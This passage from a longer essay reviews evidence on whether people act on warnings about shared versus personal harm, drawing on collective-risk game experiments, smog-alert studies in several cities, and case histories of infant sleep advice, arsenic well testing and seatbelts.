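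Cooperation collapsed in the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold. Sixteen bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, the other four still faced a risk of at least 80 percent, and all 20 suffered the loss. The students in these groups nevertheless proposed higher targets than those who knew the threshold, about 167 chips on average against 150. They pledged nearly 16 chips each but bought about 8. Roughly a fifth of them bought at least what they had pledged, compared with 98 percent of the students who knew the threshold.

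In a follow-up experiment in 2014, the same two researchers kept these prices and losses but varied how uncertain the threshold was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports the results, shown in the last column below. The middle column gives the calculated value of one more chip within the range to a buyer who cares only about expected money.

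| Where the threshold lies | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches it | 80% |

No group succeeded until a chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. Better information therefore helped only when it was precise enough to make each student's own contribution worthwhile. But selfishness doesn't explain everything, because more than a third of the students who faced an uncertain threshold in the 2012 experiment bought exactly ten chips, when a purely selfish student would have bought none. They were apparently using up the cheap chips to do at least something for the group.

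Scientific warnings usually arrive after people have fallen into habits, so Hurlstone and colleagues had 40 groups of six play ten rounds and gave some groups better information halfway through. At first, most groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between $0 and $240. After round five, ten groups learned unexpectedly that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten that it was between $108 and $132. The average chance of avoiding the loss was 42 percent with no warning, 38 percent with the wider range and 61 percent with the narrower one. Groups that knew from the start that the threshold was $120 had a 90 percent chance.

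The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Most groups that got the precise warning aimed for the middle of the range. Contributing $22 each would have eliminated the risk, but on average they gave just over $20 each and were left with a 39 percent risk. Only two of the ten groups contributed enough to eliminate it.

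Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that scientists can locate climate thresholds precisely enough to deter free riders. They recommend treaties whose members set the penalties themselves, for instance by restricting trade with countries that stay out. In terms of their game, such a penalty would make a chip worth more to its buyer even if no one knew where the threshold was.

### When information costs money

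In those experiments, players got information about the threshold for free. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model and simulations, with no human players, to study a population whose members can pay for it. Members form groups of eight, and each can contribute a tenth of their money. If too few contribute, everyone in the group risks losing what they have. The number of contributors required changes each time, and only members who pay can learn it. Members tend to copy others who earn more.

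In the model, contributing pays when

chance of the loss × chance that one's own contribution is decisive > share of one's money contributed

If every threshold from zero to eight is equally likely, the chance of being decisive is one in nine. Giving a tenth of one's money then pays only if the risk of the loss is above 90 percent.

Knowing the threshold is useful to someone only if it changes what they do. For example, a person who would otherwise always contribute can use the information to avoid wasted contributions, which saves them at most the cost of contributing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that this limit on the information's value holds for every buyer.

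When information cost a tenth as much as a contribution, groups avoided the loss more often than groups that could not buy information, at almost every level of risk. When it cost as much as a contribution, few people bought it, and groups did worse than if it had not been available. Even when information was cheap, the simulated buyers would have earned more by not buying it and choosing the better of always or never contributing. They followed crude rules, such as contributing whenever the group needed at least four contributors, and ignored whether their own contribution was likely to be decisive. Their contributions still helped many groups avoid the loss.

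If people who buy information about the risk share it, one informed member can coordinate a whole group, and cooperation begins at lower levels of risk. But below the level where cooperation begins, buyers earn less than the people who rely on them, so finding out about a shared danger becomes a public good that others can free-ride on.

In another version, people passed information along a network. Small errors in the retelling did little harm, but false reports that no contributions were needed did much more, especially when they came from the best-connected people. Many false sources could bring cooperation close to collapse. Buyers limited the damage because each started a competing chain of accurate reports. Success recovered after the false sources disappeared.

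An experiment with real players gives some support to the model's optimistic side. In Xu and Stangenberg (2025), cited by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, groups facing an uncertain threshold provided more when members could pay to learn its exact value, and more still when the others could see who had paid.

### Protecting oneself or preventing the harm

Players in all these games can reduce their risk only by helping the group, whereas people on a smoggy day can also protect themselves. In *Climate change in a public goods game*, Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2010) let players choose between protecting themselves (adaptation) and reducing the group's risk (mitigation). The possible disaster was much worse for some players than for others, but its severity made no significant difference to how much they spent on mitigation. This fits the smog arithmetic, but a single experiment that finds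 no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

Information about a shared danger can still increase giving among people who get no money back. In *Stabilizing the Earth's climate is not a losing game* (2006), Milinski, Semmann, Krambeck and Marotzke let students pay into an account that financed a newspaper advertisement about climate change. The students gave more after reading expert information about the climate, and also gave more when the others could see who had paid. The second result suggests that some cared about their reputation as well as the climate.

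The risk people personally face also affects whether they cooperate. Vicens and colleagues describe a game by Burton-Chellew and colleagues in which cooperation fell when the richer players faced a lower risk than the poorer ones. The richer players had less personal reason to contribute, even though they had the most to give.

### Messages about oneself and about other people

A message trial varies whether people read about an action's benefit to themselves or to everyone else, while the action and its effects stay the same. This avoids the difficulty of comparing actions as different as wearing a seatbelt and giving up a car journey. But someone who washes their hands to protect others also protects themselves, so these trials compare two reasons for taking the same action, not an action that helps the person who takes it with one that doesn't.

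The largest set of trials dates from the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Don't get it or don't spread it* (2021), Jordan, Yoeli and Rand recruited 6,850 Americans online and showed them advice about preventing infection. One version emphasized the danger to the reader, another the danger to the public, and a third both. In mid-March 2020, the public version raised people's intentions to take precautions more than the personal version did, and the combined version did no better than the public one. In the second half of April, all three versions worked about equally well. In both months, people's intentions were more closely related to how threatening they thought the virus was to the public than to themselves.

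This is a real difficulty for a simple version of the first claim, but how serious it is depends on what the participants were deciding. Washing hands and keeping a distance took fairly little effort and protected the people who did them, whichever version of the message they had read. The participants also only stated what they intended to do. People may find it easier to promise a public-spirited action than to keep it up, as the students with the poker chips showed.

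In December 2020, the researchers tried to measure an action by testing the three messages on 152,556 newsletter subscribers and counting how many signed up for a contact-tracing app. The combined message seemed to do best, but the randomisation was flawed, so the three groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

Miyajima and Murakami (2021) repeated the American study in Japan, in *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention*. Among 1,583 people, the personal, public and combined messages equally raised intentions to take precautions. In a second study of 1,686 people, a message about protecting one's family did about as well as the others. The public message's advantage in March 2020 therefore seems specific to the United States at that time. Miyajima and Murakami suggest that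 once people regard precautions as essential, it may not matter much whom a message says the precautions protect.

For *It's Not All About Me*, Grant and Hofmann (2011) put signs beside soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. Some signs told staff that hand hygiene prevents "you" from catching diseases, and others replaced "you" with "patients". Staff used significantly more soap and gel where the sign mentioned patients, but the sign about their own health had no significant effect. In a second experiment in the same hospital, trained observers secretly recorded how often staff washed their hands and found the same pattern.

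Grant and Hofmann attribute this to health workers' overconfidence about their own resistance to infection. After years of exposure without falling ill, a nurse may not believe that the sign applies to her, so it has little effect. She has no such reason to doubt that her patients are vulnerable. The benefit to others is also more concentrated than the benefit of parking a car, which is spread thinly over a crowd. By cleaning her hands, one nurse may spare the patient she is about to see a serious infection.

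Trials of vaccination messages show more directly how the effort required affects people's willingness to protect others. A vaccine protects the person who has it and makes it harder for a disease to reach everyone else, an effect known as herd immunity. Betsch, Böhm and Korn (2013), in *Inviting free-riders or appealing to prosocial behavior?*, explained herd immunity to 342 people online. When the message stressed that unvaccinated people benefit from others' vaccinations, fewer people intended to get vaccinated. When it stressed that one's own vaccination protects others, intentions rose, but only if getting the vaccine took little effort.

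Freeman, Loe and colleagues (2021) tested written information about COVID-19 vaccines on more than 18,000 British adults, in *Effects of different types of written vaccination information on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the UK*. None of the texts changed the minds of people who were willing or merely doubtful. Among those who strongly resisted vaccination, information about the personal benefit reduced hesitancy more than information about the benefit to society. These people presumably saw the vaccine as most dangerous or objectionable, and so found it hardest to accept. Both trials measured only attitudes or intentions, but their results agree with the heeding condition that an appeal on behalf of strangers works better when the action is easy.

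Asensio and Delmas came closest to testing a message about a widely shared harm, in *Nonprice incentives and energy conservation* (2015). They metered 118 Los Angeles households' electricity use, appliance by appliance, for eight months. Some households received regular messages about how much money they could save. Others learned how many pounds of pollutants their electricity use produced, and that such pollution contributes to childhood asthma and cancer. The health messages worked better than the messages about money. Households that received the health messages used 8 percent less electricity than a control group, and those with children used up to 19 percent less.

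This experiment measured actual electricity use, and one household's saving makes no noticeable difference to the air it breathes. The result therefore supports the view that people will sometimes act to reduce a shared harm without a law or a payment. The sample was small, though, and came from a single housing complex for university families. Parents who read about childhood asthma may also have taken the message as a warning about their own children, even though switching off a lamp could hardly protect them. The effort was modest too, since a family can cut its electricity use by 8 percent with small changes at home, and doing so also lowers its bill.

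## Natural experiments: smog alerts that ask for both responses

The Los Angeles families who used less electricity after reading about childhood asthma had received one kind of message. A smog alert can warn a whole city about personal and shared harm at once. If residents follow one piece of advice and ignore the other, differences in location, hazard or trust in the agency can't explain why. Alerts therefore offer the closest comparison of the two kinds of warning outside the laboratory.

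But Cutter and Neidell, in *Voluntary Information Programs and Environmental Regulation*, found that alert days in the San Francisco Bay Area were on average 14 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than other days in the ozone season. Heat can keep people out of parks and put them into air-conditioned cars even without an alert, so comparing alert days with all other days would confuse the effect of the warning with that of the weather.

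### Comparing days on either side of a trigger

*Regression discontinuity* is a way around this problem. In the early 2000s, the authorities in Atlanta issued an alert whenever forecasters predicted that the next day's ozone would peak at 85 parts per billion or more. A forecast of 84 produced no alert, although the air and the weather on such a day were practically the same. Residents could not control which side of the threshold a day fell on, so if their behaviour changes abruptly at 85, the alert is the likely cause.

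Few days have a forecast of exactly 84 or 85, so researchers use all the days within some window around the trigger. They fit one trend to the days below it and another to the days above it, and extend both to the trigger itself:

effect of the alert = behaviour at 85 predicted from alert days − behaviour at 85 predicted from other days

A narrower window around the alert trigger reduces the risk of bias because the days being compared are more alike, but it leaves fewer of them. When Cutter and Neidell kept only days within 20 parts per billion of the Bay Area's trigger and adjusted for the forecast, the temperature gap between days with and without alerts shrank from 14 degrees to about one.

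The method measures the response to the announcement, not the response to the smog itself. A runner who stays home because the air looks brown would have done the same at 84 parts per billion.

### Atlanta's park and roads

Noonan used the 85 trigger to study both responses in Atlanta. News outlets and highway signs carried the alerts, which included advice on cutting both emissions and exposure. Transit fares stayed the same on alert days, so drivers had no new financial reason to leave the car at home.

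To measure self-protection, two students sat on benches in Piedmont Park, in central Atlanta, on 35 days in the summer of 2005. In 124 half-hour sessions, they noted the size of each group that passed, its members' apparent ages and what they were doing. Near the trigger, about 43 percent of passers-by were exercising. An alert made passers-by 16 to 33 percentage points less likely to be exercising, depending on the width of the window. It also lowered the share of people over 60 by about 5 points, except in the widest window, where the fall was smaller. The total number of passers-by did not change significantly.

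Groups were also larger on alert days. Noonan suggests that this may be because people who come alone can change their plans more easily, or because joggers slowed to a walk and walkers tend to bunch together. If joggers did slow down, some of them protected themselves without giving up their trip to the park.

These results rest on less evidence than the roughly 4,000 recorded groups suggest, because only seven of the 35 days had alerts and everyone who passed on one of those days had the same forecast and weather. When Noonan treated each half-hour session as a single observation, the share of people exercising fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, but the fall was no longer statistically significant. The share of older people still fell significantly in the wider windows, by about 2 points, but the students saw only about 110 older people all summer. The finding that total use did not change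 is also weak. An average session counted 49 passers-by, and the margin of error on the change was at least 40, so the data are consistent with use falling by half.

To measure driving, Noonan used travel diaries that 991 households kept during the 2001 ozone season, on days assigned at random by the survey. His estimates ranged from 17 percent less driving on alert days to 18 percent more, depending on the window and how he weighted the households, and none was statistically significant. In the widest window of his main analysis, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 39 percent to a rise of about 37 percent, so drivers could easily have cut their mileage by a tenth without the study detecting it.

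When Noonan excluded two households that had each driven more than 500 miles in a day, the average household did drive less on alert days, by 27 to 51 miles. That is a third or more of a typical day's mileage, which is hard to believe. The reduction also disappeared when he counted only driving before 5 pm, the driving that can affect the same day's ozone.

Altruists who drove less might have cancelled out worried people who drove more. In that case, households' mileage should have varied more on alert days, but Noonan found that it varied less. There was also a hint that alerts increased driving. The survey included only households that made trips, and more of them than expected appear just above the trigger, so alerts may have made people slightly more likely to go out.

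The Atlanta results therefore provide some evidence that people in the park protected themselves, but little evidence either way about whether drivers cut back. A significant result for one group in 2005 and an insignificant result for another in 2001 do not show that the two responses differed.

### Self-protection and alert fatigue in Los Angeles

Better evidence of self-protection comes from Southern California. The trigger there was 200 parts per billion of ozone over one hour, and the alerts also encouraged people to share rides. Neidell (2004), in *Information, Behavior, and Biology*, compared alert days with days when ozone was just as high but forecasters had failed to predict it. Between 1983 and 1998, attendance at the Los Angeles Zoo, an observatory and a botanical garden was 4 to 9 percent lower on alert days. Local residents, who could more easily come another day, responded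 more than tourists.

Hospital admissions for asthma and bronchitis also fell, and Neidell estimates that each accurate alert saved about $400,000 in hospital costs. He found no such fall among working-age adults, perhaps because they have the most trouble changing their plans.

The alerts had no effect on carbon monoxide levels, which Neidell used as a stand-in for car emissions. He concludes that people stayed away from the attractions to protect their own health, not out of altruism. But carbon monoxide is a crude measure, and a 2 or 3 percent fall in traffic might not have shown up in it. The air-quality agency also contacted schools directly, so some of the missing visitors may have been pupils whose teachers had cancelled a trip. In that case, an institution decided how to respond, even though the warning was about personal harm.

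Even self-protection fades quickly. Noonan describes later work by Graff Zivin and Neidell, who found that people changed their plans on the first day of a smoggy spell but had largely returned to normal by the second. Researchers call this *alert fatigue*. People may still believe the warning but find it harder to keep acting on it. A family can easily put off the zoo until tomorrow, but putting it off for a week may mean not going at all.

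### Driving in the Bay Area, with and without free trains

The Bay Area's programme, Spare the Air, provides the clearest evidence that some drivers respond to a request made for everyone's benefit. Cutter and Neidell studied 23 alerts between 2001 and 2004, comparing traffic counts from 92 points on Bay Area freeways with counts from 50 points in Los Angeles, which had no such programme. Alerts reduced traffic by 2.5 to 3.5 percent. Drivers were probably not reacting to the forecast itself, because the agency did not publicize what triggered an alert, and the researchers had to contact it several times to find someone who knew.

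Traffic fell during and just after the morning rush and again after 8 pm, but not during the evening rush. Cutter and Neidell think people mainly gave up optional trips, because traffic should have fallen in both rush hours if many commuters had left their cars at home. In a telephone survey they cite, only about 15 percent of the trips people cut because of an alert were for work. The fall after 8 pm came too late to reduce that day's ozone, which peaks in the afternoon. Perhaps drivers did not know this, or they wanted the warm glow of helping and cut trips at the hour when it was easiest.

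Ozone did not fall significantly, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Cutter and Neidell also point out that when some drivers voluntarily stay at home, the roads clear and driving becomes more attractive to everyone else, which partly offsets the reduction in traffic.

From 2004 the programme also offered free public transit on some alert days. Sexton (2010), in *Rationing Public Goods by Cooperation or Pecuniary Incentives*, separated the effect of the appeal from that of the free fares, using data from 57 alert days between 2002 and 2009, 12 of them with free fares. The appeal alone cut car trips by about 2.5 percent. Free fares increased car trips by 4.5 to 5.5 percent, so traffic on those days was higher than with no alert. Ridership on BART, the regional rail system, rose by almost 9 percent when it was free. Sexton suggests that the free rides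 mostly went to people making extra trips, that regular passengers drove to avoid the crowds, and that the small financial reward may have weakened the sense of doing a good deed.

The free-fare result is less certain than it looks. Sexton had 1,275 traffic counters, but they all recorded the same 12 free-fare days, and anything else unusual about those days would have affected traffic at every counter. Cutter and Neidell allowed for such shared events, and their standard errors were about 16 times as large as his. *Air Quality Alerts and Don't Drive Appeals* (Dangel and Goeschl, 2025) lists a 2012 version of Sexton's study among those that found appeals ineffective.

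Sexton did find signs that people cooperated by carpooling, which let them keep their commute and most of its convenience. Traffic in carpool lanes rose by up to 3.65 percent during the hours when solo drivers could not use them, while traffic in the next lane mostly fell. The response to the appeal almost disappeared when alerts fell on consecutive days, as it had at the Los Angeles attractions.

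### When people avoid smog by driving

The two halves of an alert can conflict for bus passengers, who have to wait outdoors, as they do for the cyclist who drives to avoid the ozone. In Cutter and Neidell's model, an alert makes public transit more attractive because riding it gives passengers a warm glow, and less attractive because riding it exposes them to ozone. Cancelling a trip gives the same warm glow without the exposure. Their data fit this pattern loosely. BART ridership seemed to rise a little around the morning and evening rush hours and dip at about 3 pm, when ozone peaks, but most of these changes were within the margin of error.

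In Salt Lake City the conflict may have been strong enough to increase traffic overall. In *Do Air Quality Alerts Reduce Traffic?*, Tribby, Miller and colleagues analysed ten years of data from 28 traffic counters, covering summer ozone and winter particle pollution. On alert days, traffic fell slightly in the city centre but rose by more near the edge of the metropolitan area, especially on the canyon roads to the east. They attribute the increase to people driving out to escape the bad air. According to Dangel and Goeschl, the group's published study put the overall increase at 3 to 4 percent. Dangel and Goeschl also cite Caplan (2023), whose study suggests that the milder "yellow" alerts in northern Utah may also have increased driving.

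Traffic counters don't show why people drove, so escape is only one possible explanation. The increase was also clearer on yellow days than on red ones, even though the air was worse on red days and people had more reason to leave. Still, if people were driving to escape the smog, the personal-harm warning worked so well that it defeated the collective-harm warning issued with it. Drivers who left for the mountains would have breathed cleaner air while adding exhaust to the air everyone else breathed. This would be a real example of the excessive self-protection that Shogren and Crocker predicted in theory.

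### Stuttgart: an appeal without the health warning

From January 2016 to April 2020, the German city of Stuttgart ran a programme that largely avoided this conflict. It asked motorists not to drive when the weather was likely to trap particle pollution in the city's valley. Officials stressed that everyone would enjoy a better quality of life if many people switched from driving, and did not explicitly warn residents about their own health. Stuttgart was a promising place to try voluntary restraint. It had a Green party mayor, 24 regional and suburban train lines, 19 light-rail lines and 390 bus lines, and it cut transit fares during each appeal.

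Dangel and Goeschl set out a model of how officials might have expected the appeal to work. In simplified notation:

fall in traffic = (G + D) / (T − E)

G is the good feeling of leaving the car at home, and D is the saving from cheaper fares. T is each driver's loss from the delay that extra traffic causes. When T is large, more drivers return as the road empties, so traffic falls less. E is the guilt of driving while others have stopped. It has the opposite effect because each person who stops makes the remaining drivers feel guiltier. The model assumes that E is smaller than T. If guilt fades during a long appeal, E shrinks and traffic rises again.

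In two telephone surveys of about 1,000 people each in early 2016, 90 to 92 percent had heard of the alerts, and 15 to 25 percent said they drove less on alert days. Dangel and Goeschl compared traffic at 56 counters in Stuttgart with traffic at 20 in Munich, a city with similar weather and pollution but no appeals. Traffic in Stuttgart fell by about 0.8 percent on ordinary working days with an appeal, which was not statistically significant. If a fifth of drivers accounted for that fall, each of them cut only about 4 percent of their driving. Some respondents probably exaggerated or remembered only the days when they did drive less. The surveys also took place when the programme was new, while the traffic data cover four years.

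The response was larger than average at the start of each appeal. Traffic fell by more than 2 percent on the first day and by more than 3 percent on the second and third, then the effect weakened. When an appeal followed at least nine days without one, traffic in the city centre fell by almost 5 percent, but after a shorter break it did not change noticeably. Stuttgart had appeals on 250 of the 733 days studied, in episodes averaging almost six days, so drivers had little time to recover between them.

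Fading guilt may explain this fatigue, or people may have postponed trips that they could not put off indefinitely. Postponement is supported by two findings: traffic was also lower in the last two days of an appeal, after the city had announced when the appeal would end, and there were signs of a rebound soon afterwards. The fatigue in Los Angeles also supports this explanation, because visitors who stayed away from the zoo to protect their own lungs had no guilt to wear off. Fatigue is therefore poor evidence that concern for strangers is especially short-lived.

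Some of Stuttgart's traffic may only have moved to the edge of the city, where many counters recorded more cars on appeal days. Perhaps commuters drove that far, parked and took the cheaper train into the centre. Dangel and Goeschl doubt that traffic fell enough overall to meaningfully reduce pollution, though they did not measure this.

The Stuttgart results weaken two explanations for the weak response in American cities, because drivers in Stuttgart had plenty of trains and officials were not telling them to avoid the outdoor air. However, about 73 percent of the people who worked in the city still travelled by car or motorcycle, and they may have been the ones who would find it hardest to switch. The city also cut fares at the same time, so we cannot tell from the data what effect the appeal would have had alone.

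The appeals were part of a plan the authorities adopted after a city-centre monitor repeatedly recorded illegal levels of particles. The plan also banned the most polluting vehicles from a low-emission zone and prohibited wood-burning stoves during alerts. Compulsory measures don't always work either. Cutter and Neidell cite a study that found no significant effect on ozone when Mexico City banned each car from the roads one day a week.

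### Separating the cost from the beneficiary

| Place | Self-protection on alert days | Traffic on alert days |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta (Noonan) | Fewer people exercising in the park | No clear change, with a very wide margin of error |
| Los Angeles (Neidell) | Attendance at outdoor attractions down 4–9% | No change in carbon monoxide |
| Bay Area (Cutter and Neidell) | Possible dip in afternoon rail trips | Down 2.5–3.5% |
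| Salt Lake City (Tribby and colleagues) | Possibly driving out of the city | Slightly down in the centre, up more at the edge |
| Stuttgart (Dangel and Goeschl) | Not studied | Down less than 1% on average, about 3% in the first three days |

People generally seem to follow the advice about their own lungs more than the request to drive less. But skipping a run is much easier than changing a commute, and in most of these studies the easier action is also the one that protects the person who takes it.

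The gap may also be smaller than it appears. The two most informative figures are the 4 to 9 percent fall in attendance in Los Angeles and the 2.5 to 3.5 percent fall in traffic in the Bay Area. Every visit to a zoo is optional, but many car journeys are not. If half of the Bay Area's traffic was optional and the whole reduction came from that half, optional driving fell by 5 to 7 percent, about as much as visits to the zoo. Nobody measured the optional share, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how far differences in how hard the two activities are to give up could explain the results.

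Differences between groups do not settle the matter. Older people and children have the most to lose from smog, and Noonan reports that they accounted for most of the fall in attendance at the Los Angeles attractions. The heeding condition predicts this when the personal benefit, r × L, is large. But retired people and children on holiday also have more free time in the afternoon than office workers.

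A better experiment would first measure how much people must be paid to take each action. On ordinary days, researchers could offer randomly chosen residents different sums to skip outdoor exercise or leave the car at home, and record how many accepted each offer. On alert days, they could send other randomly chosen residents either the health advice or the request to drive less, without payment, and record what they did. They could then express each response as the payment that would have produced it on an ordinary day. If the health advice stopped as many runs as a payment of $5, while the request prevented as many car journeys as a payment of 50 cents, the inconvenience of giving up the car could not explain the difference. If each message worked as well as a payment of $2, people would be giving the two messages equal weight, even if far more of them skipped a run than left the car at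 home.

Each household should receive only one message, so that people trying to avoid the smog are not also deciding whether to wait at a bus stop. The researchers should contact only a small share of the city's drivers, because a large response would clear the roads and tempt others to drive. They should also leave at least nine days between alerts, or they may measure fatigue from repeated alerts instead.

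## Case histories of personal harm: when self-interest was enough and when it was not

A smog alert lasts a few days at most, so it cannot show whether people will follow advice for years. Four older warnings have run for decades. They advise people to lay babies on their backs, stop drinking from wells that contain arsenic, wear a seatbelt, and test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas. These are personal-harm warnings, unlike those about second-hand smoke or aerosol sprays. Information persuaded many people to change how they laid babies down and which wells they used, but it did much less for seatbelt use and radon testing, so self-interest was not always enough.

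### Infant sleep

According to *Cardiac Ion Channelopathies and the Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*, about 1.4 or 1.5 of every 1,000 American babies in the 1980s died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained sudden death of a baby. The Back to Sleep campaign, which began in the United States in 1994, urged parents to put babies to sleep on their backs instead of their fronts.

The advice to put babies to sleep on their backs cost nothing to follow, and the benefit was large. If it lowers a baby's risk of dying by 1 in 2,000, and parents value the baby's life at the $6 million that Viscusi and Gayer's wage figures imply for workers' own lives, following it is worth $3,000 to them. Parents responded, and the share of American babies sleeping on their backs rose from 17 percent in 1993 to 72 percent in 2007, according to survey figures in *International time trends in sudden unexpected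 infant death, 1969–2012*.

SIDS deaths fell steeply, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall was real. One coroner may record a death as SIDS where another would write "accidental suffocation" or "unknown cause", so a change in coroners' habits can look like a fall in SIDS. In *Changes in the classification of sudden unexpected infant deaths*, Malloy and MacDorman examined deaths of American infants aged one month to one year. Between 1999 and 2001 the SIDS rate fell by 17.4 percent, but the overall death rate at that age did not change significantly. Increases in deaths recorded as suffocation or unknown cause accounted for 90 percent of the fall.

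Relabelling explains the later fall in SIDS deaths much better than the earlier one. It cannot change the combined total of sudden unexpected infant deaths, which the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018) reports fell by 44.6 percent between 1990 and 1998. From 1999 to 2015 that total fell by only 7.2 percent. Canadian figures also point to a real fall. *Temporal trends in sudden infant death syndrome in Canada* reports a drop from 78.4 SIDS deaths per 100,000 births in the early 1990s to 34.6 a decade later. Only one of the categories that might have absorbed relabelled deaths grew, and it grew by 1.2 per 100,000.

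The timing is a bigger problem for crediting the campaigns with the decline. *Sudden infant death syndrome* reports that deaths began to fall in the United States in 1989, five years before Back to Sleep, and in the United Kingdom in 1988, three years before the British campaign. Some parents may have heard the advice early, but only 17 percent of American babies slept on their backs in 1993, so something else was probably saving lives too. HealthDay's *Non-Sleep Factors Also Key to SIDS Risk Reduction* (2015) describes an analysis by Goldstein and colleagues, which found that SIDS deaths fell by 71 percent between 1983 and 2012, while infant deaths from other causes fell by 38 to 43 percent. But much of the fall in SIDS came between 1994 and 1996, just after the American campaign started. Back to Sleep therefore probably caused a good part of the fall in the mid-1990s, but not the whole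 decline since the 1980s.

The same parents did not change everything that put their babies at risk. A mother's smoking roughly doubles the odds of SIDS, yet *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome and prenatal maternal smoking* notes that smoking among mothers stayed the same while babies' sleeping position changed. The campaign did not concentrate on smoking, so this is not a fair comparison of the two pieces of advice. The result still fits the heeding condition, because quitting is much harder than turning a baby over.

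Even free advice has not reached everyone. *Infant Care Practices, Caregiver Awareness of Safe Sleep Advice* reviews studies in which the share of parents who always put their babies to sleep on their backs ranged from 48.9 percent in an American group to 96.7 percent in a Japanese one. *Vital Signs* (Bombard, Kortsmit and colleagues, 2018) reports about 3,500 sleep-related infant deaths a year in the United States.

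### Arsenic in Bangladeshi wells

The advice about arsenic was more trouble to follow, because it meant using someone else's well every day. Bangladeshi villagers drank mostly from ponds until the 1970s, when aid agencies and the government encouraged them to drill wells to avoid waterborne disease. Nobody knew then that much of the groundwater contained natural arsenic, which has no taste or smell. Its earlier effects take 5 to 15 years to appear, and cancers take 20 years or more.

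Between 1999 and 2003, a programme created by the World Bank tested five million wells in Bangladesh for arsenic, free of charge. Testers painted a well red if it had more than 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, the national limit, and green if it had less (Balasubramanya, Pfaff and colleagues, 2013, *Evolution of households' responses to the groundwater arsenic crisis in Bangladesh*). Arsenic levels vary so much within a village that a family with a red well often had a neighbour with a green one.

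Madajewicz, Pfaff and colleagues (2007), in *Can information alone change behavior?*, studied households in Araihazar, a district where a Columbia University team had tested the wells for arsenic. Learning that their well was unsafe made households 37 percentage points more likely to change wells within a year. Arsenic levels were unrelated to household characteristics, so the test result is the likely cause of the difference. Those who switched spent about fifteen times as long fetching water, but their trips had been very short before, because they had mostly been using a well at home. In the villages that Balasubramanya and colleagues surveyed later, an unsafe well was on average 46 metres from the nearest safe one.

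General warnings on television did not make people switch wells. The heeding condition suggests that this was because r, the reduction in risk from switching, is zero for a family that knows only that many wells contain arsenic. Such a family has no reason to think the neighbour's water is safer than its own. The test result makes r large for families with unsafe wells, and the other families learn that they have no reason to switch.

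The response lasted, unlike the response to smog alerts. When Balasubramanya and colleagues returned in 2008 to households first interviewed in 2005, 88 percent of those who had left an unsafe well by 2005 were still using the well they had moved to, and none had gone back to the old one. Other households had switched since 2005, doubling the share that had ever done so. These figures are self-reported, and 22 percent of households contradicted their 2005 answer about whether they had switched. The share that had forgotten or misremembered their test result was also 22 percent, and included some of the same households. Much of the paint had washed off by then, and households that remembered wrongly were more likely to leave a safe well than an unsafe one.

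The share of people who switched wells also varied with who informed them. *Reduction in Urinary Arsenic Levels in Response to Arsenic Mitigation Efforts* reports that 58 percent of participants with unsafe wells switched where the Columbia team stayed on, labelled the wells and held health education sessions. In a neighbouring area where the national programme had only tested the wells, 27 percent of households stopped using unsafe ones. In other parts of the country where UNICEF had tested wells, 38 percent switched. Nobody assigned the areas at random, and the Columbia area also got new community wells, so the team's presence may not explain the whole gap.

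Far fewer people had their water tested when they had to pay. Barnwal et al. (2017) offered arsenic tests at different prices in the Indian state of Bihar. At 10 rupees, 69 percent of households bought one, but at 50 rupees, about a day's income per person, only 22 percent did. Maertens, Tarozzi and colleagues found in *Demand for Information on Environmental Health Risk* that only one household in four in Bangladesh would pay about $0.60 for a test. Self-interest was enough to make many families act once they learned their water was contaminated, but most would not pay a day's income to find out, so governments and aid agencies had to pay for the tests.

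Fewer people now seem to be dying as a result. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) describes a study that followed adults in Araihazar for two decades. Their average urinary arsenic level fell by more than half between 2000 and 2018. People whose level went from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as those whose level stayed high. The researchers adjusted for age, education and smoking, but people who manage to change their water may also look after their health in ways the researchers didn't record. Columbia Climate School's *Reducing Arsenic in Drinking Water Cuts Risk of Death* (2025) credits the fall in exposure to deeper wells, some of them drilled by the government, as well as to switching. About 17 million Bangladeshis still drink water above the national limit, according to *Low-cost informational intervention reduced drinking water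 arsenic exposure in Bangladesh*.

### Seatbelts

Seatbelt use became near-universal only where governments made it compulsory and enforced the law. This makes it closer to a failure of public warnings than to the triumph people often call it.

The best early test of a warning alone took place in the 1970s. Robertson, Kelley and colleagues, in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, showed seatbelt messages on one of two cables in a television system built for market research. They then compared drivers from the households on each cable and found no significant difference in belt use. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, reports that a broader campaign of radio and television announcements in 1971 had little effect on belt use or attitudes, judging by 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews.

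Lichtenstein and her co-authors at Decision Research, in Oregon, cite surveys in which most people knew that seat belts prevent injury, but only a small percentage of motorists wore them, so ignorance was not the main problem. Viscusi's updating formula predicts this when a campaign repeats what its audience already believes.

It is harder to explain why people who knew the benefit of seat belts did not wear them. Suppose a belt lowers a driver's risk of dying by 1 in 10 million on each trip, which adds up to 1 in 250 over 40,000 trips. At $6 million a life, wearing it is worth 60 cents a trip. That is probably more than a few seconds' trouble is worth to the driver, so the heeding condition holds on every trip. But a driver who rounds 1 in 10 million down to zero will never buckle up. Lichtenstein and her co-authors mention perceived risk among the reasons people gave for not wearing belts.

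Unlike a law against driving on smoggy days, a seatbelt law makes drivers accept a benefit that each of them could have had alone. People may therefore have ignored the two warnings for different reasons, even though both hazards needed a law.

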